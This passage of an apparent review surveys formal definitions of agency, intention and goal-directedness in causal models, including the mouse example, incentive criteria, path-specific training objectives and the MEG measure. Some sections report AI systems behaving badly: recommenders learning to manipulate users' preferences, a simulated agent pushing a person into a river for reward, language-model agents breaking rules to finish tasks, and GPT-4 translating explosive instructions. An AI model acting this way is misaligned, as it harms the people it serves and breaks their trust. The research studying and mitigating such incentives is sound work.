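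Agents violate both parts of this principle. Changing q changes the mouse's policy, so one mechanism influences another. The policy also provides information about q, since anyone who knows that p is above one half and that the mouse's policy is to go right can infer that q is at least one half. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about game-theoretic models in general. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on the principle are unreliable for data that agents helped to generate, such as data about societies or data from a reinforcement learner during training. They hope researchers can use Algorithm 1 to find where the principle fails and apply the principle only to suitable systems.

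Dependence between mechanisms does not always indicate an agent. For instance, if a recommender system predicts clicks with a model trained on past users, a change in how people react will change the predictions, although a prediction is not a decision. The tests for terminal edges exist partly to exclude such cases. In the other direction, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the translation between levels, a variable in a coarse model cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if all the mechanisms underneath it are independent, meaning that none of the system's parts adapt.

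### What counts as a mechanism

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, raises the most fundamental objection, that the theory does not define what makes a variable a mechanism rather than an ordinary variable. One can draw the mouse example with the ice, the cheese's distribution and the policy as mechanisms, or draw the same causal structure with only ordinary variables. The algorithm finds an agent in only one of these versions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also criticises the method for giving a yes-or-no answer when agency seems to be a matter of degree, and for being hard to apply in practice. It does credit the method with the possible advantage that experiments that change the environment may distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour in familiar conditions.

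Readers of the online post raised the same problem about the division of variables, and one of Kenton and colleagues replied with the bandit example. In a repeated game, ordinary variables take a new value in each round, while mechanisms persist from round to round. This answer works well for the mouse but less well for people, who can change their whole approach after a single event. If someone learns halfway through a round that the heater now cools the room, their policy changes within that round, and the two kinds of variable are no longer clearly separate.

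*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* lists *Discovering Agents* among several approaches that model agents from the outside, and argues that what these approaches classify as an agent may depend on the level of agency the observer assumes. Abel and colleagues likewise object that the classification depends entirely on the choice of variables. Experiments on mechanisms reveal a causal connection between consequences and policy, but not whether or how the system represents those consequences internally.

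One reader concluded that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. In reply, one of Kenton and colleagues partly agrees, and does not expect an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment any time soon. The author who replied thinks the work is mainly useful for clarifying concepts. On this view, being able to run the experiments in principle is enough to give claims about agents a definite meaning.

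### Agency by degrees

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the definition into a looser and graded one, which they call functional agency. A system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when this relationship changes. It does not need to choose its own objectives. They compare five systems on all three abilities:

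| System | Basis for its actions | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | current temperature | none | none |
| Autonomous car | estimated state of the car and road | effects of its actions | adjusts to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | estimated position of the object | effects of its actions | updates its parameters |
| Language model | the session so far | correlations | adjusts to context |
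| Human | flexible knowledge and beliefs | imagined alternatives | reflects and changes strategy |

The thermostat again fails, but a language model with fixed parameters qualifies to some degree, because adjusting to the context counts as a form of adaptation. This approach avoids having to decide whether the prompt belongs in the graph, but is less precise than the original because Miehling and colleagues assign the ratings by judgement rather than experiment. Their rating of language models is the most likely to be out of date.

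### Groups as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues change the definition slightly to determine when several agents, such as the actor and critic, amount to one. They treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, not as a variable itself. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are related logically, not causally, so they should not be separate nodes. Under the revised definition, a mechanism is an agent relative to a utility function if it always responds rationally to that function.

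This definition is too broad, because a constant utility again fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when the other mechanisms change. This condition excludes the rock, but any mechanism that responds to another for purely physical reasons still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. The tests for terminal edges exclude such mechanisms.

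One simulation tests the idea of group agency with five countries and 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, by amounts that differ from person to person. The experimenters change how much individual citizens value pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and compute the resulting equilibrium among all the citizens. They then try to predict this equilibrium with a simpler model in which each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learns how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in their country's preferences.

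The simulation compares three voting rules. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule selects the outcome with the greatest total benefit and charges voters for the costs they impose on others. Median voting selects the middle preference, and a random dictator rule lets one randomly chosen citizen decide. The baseline always predicts the outcome without any change in preferences:

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
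|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The comparison slightly favours the VCG rule, because the simpler model assumes that the changes affect only one part of a country's utility function, which Jørgensen and colleagues know to be true only for that rule. The model still predicts median voting nearly as well. Under a random dictator, the outcome depends on which citizen is chosen, so no single set of preferences can predict what the country will do.

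## Telling what an agent aims at from what it merely causes

Most actions have effects that are not part of their purpose. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He knew the car would be destroyed, but that isn't why he lit the fire. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues could be used to identify Bob's decision and his utility, but the fire, the payment and the wrecked car would all count as chance variables.

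Suppose Bob gains 10 units of utility from the payment, loses 1 from the effort of lighting the fire, and loses 2 if Alice loses her car, because he likes her. The garage itself doesn't affect his utility. Burning it gives him 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 and leaving it alone gives him 0, so he burns it. In the causal influence diagram, one path runs from his decision through the fire and the payment to his utility, and another runs through the fire and the car. A direct arrow from his decision to his utility represents the effort.

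### Incentives to control a variable

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent's influence on a variable X matters to its utility. To isolate this influence, they imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. They write the resulting utility as U with the subscript X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some decision d gives

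E_π*[U_{X_d}] ≠ E_π*[U].

If the agent observes anything before deciding, both expectations are conditional on what it observes.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means that some model with this graph has the incentive, but not necessarily every such model. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the two expectations are equal. If there is one, we can choose functions that copy the decision along the path to the utility, so that the decision affects utility only through X.

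The criterion excludes variables that would be useful to control but that the agent can't influence. It also excludes effects the agent doesn't care about. If Bob were indifferent to Alice, no arrow would run from the car to his utility, and he would have no incentive to control what happens to the car. Because he does care, the criterion includes the car as well as the fire and the payment. His utility would be 2 higher if he could burn the garage without damaging the car. An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on an outcome that it causes but would prefer to avoid, so the incentive alone doesn't show what the agent was aiming at.

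### Would the agent still have done it?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a different test. An agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its act were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Bob intends to get the insurance money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him regardless. He doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car, since he would still burn the garage for the money even if her car were going to burn anyway.

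Formally, let a be the agent's act and REF(a) a reference set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u(a′, with O′ set to its values under a)],

and no smaller subset of O′ meets this condition. The expectations use the agent's own probabilities. The table applies this test and the previous one to Bob, whose actual utility is 7:

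| Variable | Burning, with this variable as if he had not | Not burning, with this variable as if he had | Control incentive? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (means) | −1 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Payment (end) | −3 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Alice's car (side effect) | 9 | −2 | yes | no |

A control incentive requires only that the number in the second column differ from 7, while intention requires the number in the third column to be at least 7. Guaranteeing both the payment and the damage to the car would also make Bob leave the garage alone, but guaranteeing the payment is enough. The definition requires the smallest such set, so it doesn't count the damage to the car as intended.

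The definition needs sets of outcomes because a person can act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a person choosing between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, worth 5 to the person, and both require effort, worth −1. The first would also impress the person's girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please the parents, worth 2. The person takes the first job, for a total of 7. The person would not give up the job if guaranteed only the money (5) or only the girlfriend's admiration (3), but would if guaranteed both (8). The person therefore intends both.

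The verdict changes if the reference set contains only the second job. Guaranteeing the girlfriend's admiration then raises that job's value from 6 to 9, so the person intends only to impress her and takes the money for granted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the verdict depends on the reference set. Including every alternative would not remove this dependence and can give odd results. They imagine a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and picks a programme with five schools and four clinics over one with two schools and five clinics. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be better, so the definition implies that the philanthropist intends to support only schools. Comparing the choice with doing nothing implies that the philanthropist intends to support both, which is a more natural answer.

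### Intending an outcome in some circumstances

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient survives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to bring about a particular value o of O. The agent must intend to affect O, consider o possible given its act, and expect at least as much utility from o as from any other value it considers possible.

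Ward and colleagues show that this last requirement causes problems when luck is involved. Suppose that, with probability 0.01, a clerical error makes the insurer pay Bob 30 whatever he does. Burning the garage is now worth 7.2 on average and leaving it 0.3. Bob still intends to affect the payment, but the best payment he considers possible is 30. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he therefore intends to bring about the payment of 30, which he can't influence, but not the payment of 10, which is his reason for lighting the fire.

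To avoid this, Ward and colleagues specify the circumstances in which each outcome is intended. They call an assignment of values to all the background variables a setting. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y containing O, a set of settings for each variable in Y (with e among those for O), and an alternative policy π̂ such that

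E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with each variable in Y fixed to its value under π in its chosen settings].

Neither Y nor any of the sets of settings may be larger than necessary. In Bob's case, guaranteeing the payment of 10 when there is no clerical error raises the value of leaving the garage alone to 10.2, which exceeds 7.2. Adding the setting with the error changes nothing, because the insurer pays 30 in that setting anyway. The smallest set therefore omits that setting, and Bob intentionally causes the payment only when there is no error. By the same calculation, he still intentionally causes the fire but not the damage to the car.

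An agent that intentionally causes an outcome in this sense must believe that its decision can affect that outcome. The calculation uses the agent's own causal model, which matters in an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian, because in his model the pedestrian was not his uncle.

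Ward and colleagues prove that their definition has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of X only if X lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility, and every graph with such a path has some model in which the agent does so. The graph alone can therefore rule out an intention but not establish one. For example, Alice's car lies on such a path, but Bob does not intend to destroy it.

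### The recommender and its model of the user

Designers can use this graphical criterion when a system should not manipulate something. They can try to remove every path that runs through that thing to the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so there is an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The system might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

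They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts how often the user would click on each post. The recommended posts still change the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. The diagram therefore has no path from the decision through the user's opinions to utility, so under the criterion the system has no incentive to change them. The system still has an incentive to obtain predicted clicks, so it should continue to recommend posts that suit the user.

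Kenton and colleagues argue that whether this works depends on how the designers obtained the prediction model. They may well have trained it on records of past users, as is common. Suppose those users clicked on 60% of angry posts and 50% of calm ones, but only because earlier angry posts had made them angrier. The model then predicts more clicks for angry posts, so the recommender chooses them. If angry posts did not change people's opinions, users might have clicked on only 40% of them, and the recommender would have chosen calm ones. The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how posts change people, even though the current user's changed opinions have no effect on its reward.

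Unlike the ordinary diagram, a graph with mechanism variables can show this dependence. An arrow runs from the mechanism of the user's changed opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effects of earlier posts. Designers could, for instance, train it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually, which would remove the arrow between the two mechanisms. But the ordinary diagram is the same however they train the model, so one cannot tell from it whether the system is safe.

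Kenton and colleagues conclude that graph-based incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. In the recommender example, the rule that turns posts into predicted clicks must not depend on how posts change people. This assumption is often reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how the system was built, so the modeller has to check it separately.

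The definitions of intention seem to have the same weakness, since they share the graphical criterion. If we guarantee only the current user's change of opinion, the recommender has no reason to change its choice, so the test finds no intention. Its choice may change if we also fix the opinions of the past users whose clicks trained the model, so the result depends on how far back the guarantee extends.

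Even when the condition holds, the graph does not show how strong an incentive is, and the modeller must know the causal relationships. *Agent Incentives* also assumes causal decision theory, according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), and agents that follow other decision theories will face different incentives.

### Removing the incentive in training

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the proposal into a general training method. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning that a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. The system then learns to maximise only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. In practice, the designer calculates rewards as if the delicate part had developed in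 a default way, regardless of the system's current decision.

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push this person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the short path has nothing to gain by pushing, so it takes the long way.

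Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by accident and then uses the short way, for an average reward of 1.43. Under this method, then, the agent still responds to the person's position but does not change it as a means to an end.

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender with 10 user types and 10 article types, over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. Showing users a topic makes them more interested in it, and users who click become more loyal. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate but allow the system to build loyalty. They compare three defaults, in which preferences stay as they were, develop as they would under random recommendations, or follow an assumed natural drift. All three reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

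People's preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often. A system with no incentive to cause something can still cause it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, and they know of no general way to prove this.

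Systems can also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes a simulated recommender trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-term value of each action. The recommender learned a policy that changed users' preferences. The paper uses causal influence diagrams to explain this result, but the evidence does not depend on the graphical criterion.

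### Testing for intentions

The causal model inside an AI system, if it has one, is difficult to examine, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of intention that requires no knowledge of the system's beliefs or utility function. An experimenter fixes an outcome at the value it had under the system's original policy and checks whether the system now adopts a different policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have been enough, the system behaviourally intends the outcome.

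The two versions agree if the system chooses an optimal policy after every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Without these assumptions, any system that changes its behaviour for any reason can count as having intentions under the behavioural version.

Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. The definition requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, which was not feasible.

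They also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change means the first answer was intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It kept giving hints when the user said "apple" and stopped when the user said "banana". These results come from single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond this way.

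The test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome that the user knew how to make C-4. Such side effects are hard to avoid when the only way to intervene is to tell the system something.

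*Instrumental Choices* (2026) varies incentives more systematically to test when language-model agents break a rule because doing so helps with their task. Such violations were rare overall. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased them more than raising the stakes of the task did. This would be expected if the agents broke rules as a means to an end, but the study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

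A rival approach scores how close a policy comes to the best one for reaching a given outcome. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) calls this score the "intention-quotient". It can be evidence of intention, but it does not by itself separate aims from side effects. Burning the garage is the best available way for Bob both to get the payment and to destroy Alice's car, so both the aim and the side effect score high.

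Researchers also build other definitions on the causal definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception about a statement as requiring three conditions: the first agent intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the statement, and the first does not believe it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies intention to an algorithm's design, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

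### Objections from law and philosophy

Criminal law often treats near-certain side effects as intended. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft is guilty of murder, even if they would have been glad for the passengers to survive. The bomber did not intend the deaths under Ward and colleagues' definition, which they say covers only direct intent. Direct intent requires the agent to desire the outcome. In an influential account, the philosopher Michael Bratman also argues that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains.

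Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this problem by separating blame from intention. In their definition, an agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely its act made the outcome than an alternative would have, and is lower if the alternative was burdensome. Bob made it certain that Alice's car would be destroyed when he could easily have prevented it, so he can be largely to blame even if he didn't intend it.

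Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how finely the model describes events. In one version of the trolley problem, a trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever diverts it onto a loop where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, they intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision. This is uncomfortable because it lets people avoid an intention to kill by describing their plan in more detail.

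A similar problem arises when something is both a means and an end. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but leads to good grades, which add 10 and lead to a job, which adds another 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and the student would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, the student would still study for the grades. The definition therefore implies that the student intends to get good grades but not a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that makes the grades valuable in themselves. The student would still study if only this feeling or only the job were guaranteed, but not if both were, so the definition now implies that the student intends both.

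Calling an outcome intended can also sound wrong when it is unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5 million, but we would hardly say they intend to. Ward and colleagues count even improbable outcomes as intended. They follow the legal scholar Hal Ashton, who argues that otherwise people could attempt crimes with impunity whenever success was unlikely.

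Definitions disagree more deeply about whether intention requires certain states of mind. The legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), requires that an agent want an outcome, believe that its act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A model-free learner, which learns which actions earn rewards without learning to predict their results, might be said to want what its reward function favours, but it is doubtful that it has beliefs about what its actions will cause. Under the behavioural test, it could still count as intending an outcome if its training continues and it learns a new policy once the outcome is guaranteed.

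Bratman's theory also emphasises commitment to plans. Ward and colleagues address this by applying their definition to a whole policy, which includes what the agent will do later. But their formal model has only one decision, so it cannot represent an agent that chooses a policy and later abandons it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and there is still no agreed definition.

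## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

The tests for intention start with a utility function that the modeller supplies. Someone who has only a record of what a system did must infer one, and can always find one that fits. Excluding constant utility functions, which fit any behaviour, does not solve this problem. For example, a heater that is stuck on maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it runs at every step and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any fixed sequence of actions.

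In decision theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility. But Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that any behaviour maximises expected utility if the utility function can rank whole histories of actions. Saying that a system acts as if it were maximising utility is therefore informative only if we restrict the utility functions or compare this explanation with a rival one.

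### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn two of Dennett's stances into rival explanations of the same record. A device description specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs, while an agent description specifies a goal and derives the responses from it. If we explain a falling stone by its wish to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of the go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. (The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues would exclude this network, because its weights no longer change.)

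Bayes' rule then decides between the explanations. Let x be the system's inputs and y its outputs. M_d(y | x) is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g(y | x) is the same average over agents with different goals. If both explanations start out equally likely,

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

These averages handle trivial utility functions by giving longer descriptions less weight. In the ideal version, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A utility function that merely lists everything the system did is as long as the list, so it has no advantage over a device description.

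In this ideal version, the agent explanation can outscore the device explanation only by a limited margin, however long the record is, because we can also describe any agent as a device that consists of its goal and a general-purpose planner of fixed length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But this penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so everything may now look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on long goals to compensate.

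Their agents can also make mistakes, taking a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The method averages over all values of ε. If a goal makes one action best at each of T steps and the system always takes it, the system's actions have probability 1/(T + 1) under that goal, compared with 1/4^T under random choice among four actions.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The agent explanation allows four goals, one for each balloon. The device explanation allows any rule that picks a move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The table lists a score for each explanation, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the moves. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in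 favour of the explanation with the lower score.

| What the triangle does | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | near 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | near 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | near 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | near 0 |
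| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | near 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The result for the change of balloon depends on allowing agents to switch goals. If each agent must keep a single goal, the agent explanation scores 92.1, which is worse than the device explanation (lower scores are better). In the random case, guessing each move with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The method still has to divide the probability between the two, and it gives 92% to the device.

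Orseau and colleagues conclude that one can describe every physical system as either an agent or a device, and that the probability of a system being an agent is subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the method fails when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a choice between left and right is already about as short as a description can be. For example, suppose a mouse in one unchanging situation goes right T times in a row. Under the formulas from the grid experiments, the probability of this is 1/(T + 1) for both the agent and device explanations, so the mouse has a 50% chance of being an agent however often it repeats its choice.

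The second is the objection already mentioned, that accidental success, such as the rock's, can look like agency in a record of behaviour. The rock may not be the best example, since "it stays where it is" is also a very short device description. The objection is stronger when a system with complicated inner workings achieves something simple by luck.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also builds on Dennett, but its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a goal's predictions of behaviour with uniform chance instead of with a device. MEG uses one prediction for each level of success at the goal, because a single mistake would refute a prediction of only optimal behaviour.

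Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a single decision D with available information Pa, it is the average of −log π(D | Pa), and for several decisions we add up these averages. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success with that goal. Together these are the maximum entropy policies for the utility function U, and MEG is the accuracy of the best prediction among them, minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly:

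MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, and n_D is the number of options at decision D.

Consider a mouse that, unlike the one on the ice, can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and always reaches the square it chooses. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a single decision, a maximum entropy policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. To match the mouse we need

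e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8,

which gives β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation covers other mice:

| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
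| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high on MEG as one that always gets it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends this by arguing that MEG reflects how unlikely the system's performance is to be accidental, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. To distinguish the two, one can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

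Three properties follow from the definition:

- Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged.
- MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n_D over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only best or only worst one reaches the maximum.
- MEG is zero if the system's decisions cannot influence anything that the utility depends on.

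MEG adapts Brian Ziebart's method for inferring goals from behaviour. Researchers often put a utility function straight into Ziebart's formula, but the result then depends on the function's scale. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, this gives an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utility function raises this to −0.018, although the mouse's preferences are the same. MEG doesn't change, because β can halve when the utilities double.

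The second property means that scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer task offers more of it. A mouse that makes ten separate choices of this kind and gets 80% of them right scores 1.9, while a mouse that makes one perfect choice scores 0.69.

MEG avoids one of the objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach, since even a single choice between two options can score above zero. The other objection still applies, because the rock gets the maximum score if a modeller treats its size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe.

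### Unknown goals

Often we don't know what a system might be aiming at. For example, we might suspect that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. We can then choose a set of target variables and take the highest MEG across all utility functions of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions to try: one that assigns more utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns more to missing it, and one that assigns the same to both.

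To avoid trivial utility functions in MEG, the modeller leaves the system's own actions out of the target. If the utility function could depend on those actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

The choice of target also affects how means and ends appear. Suppose a set of variables S d-separates the decisions D from the target T. The measure then satisfies

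MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D),

so the system appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. To prove this, take any utility function of T and give each value of S the average utility that follows from it. Once S is known, the system's decisions make no further difference to T, so every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. The two functions therefore have the same maximum entropy policies, and any prediction available for T is also available for S.

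The mouse on the ice fits this theorem, because its choice affects its chance of getting the cheese only through its position. A utility of 0.9 for ending up on the right and 0.1 for ending up on the left gives every policy the same expected utility as the cheese does, so the mouse's behaviour can't distinguish a goal about cheese from a goal about position. The theorem doesn't apply to the mouse that sees the cheese, because the cheese's location affects both the mouse's choice and its success. This mouse wants to be on the left in some rounds and on the right in others, so it goes right half the time, and no fixed preference for a side predicts its choices better than chance. Its MEG for position alone is therefore zero.

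*Measuring Goal-Directedness* presents the theorem as useful for detecting long-term goals. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, a goal about next week will also show up as a goal about tomorrow. But MEG cannot distinguish a means from an end in such cases.

A measure based only on an agent's actual policy also cannot separate intended effects from side effects. Bob was certain to burn down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroyed Alice's car as a side effect. A wish to destroy the car predicts his behaviour as well as a wish for the money, so he gets the maximum score for both. The definitions of intention separate the two by testing whether he would act differently if one of these outcomes were going to happen anyway.

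### Computing the measure

In a Markov decision process, exactly one maximum entropy policy exists for each achievable utility, and an algorithm can find it by working backwards from the last step. At that step n, the value Q of an action is the utility it is expected to bring. At each earlier step,

Q_t = E[ U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}) ],

where the sum runs over the next actions. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t). As β grows, the term with the logarithm approaches the value of the best next action, so the policy approaches the optimal one.

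The last step of the algorithm is to find the β that best predicts the system. The slope of the prediction's accuracy with respect to β equals the system's expected utility minus that of the predicted policy. The algorithm therefore raises β when the system does better than predicted and lowers it when the system does worse. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, β = 0 predicts an expected utility of 0, but the actual value is 0.6, so the algorithm raises β until it reaches log 2. Accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one.

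When the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck at a poor solution, so the result is only a lower bound on the true MEG.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square upwards. The goal square gives +10, the cliff squares −10 and all others −1. The first experiment makes the agent act at random with probability ε:

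| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

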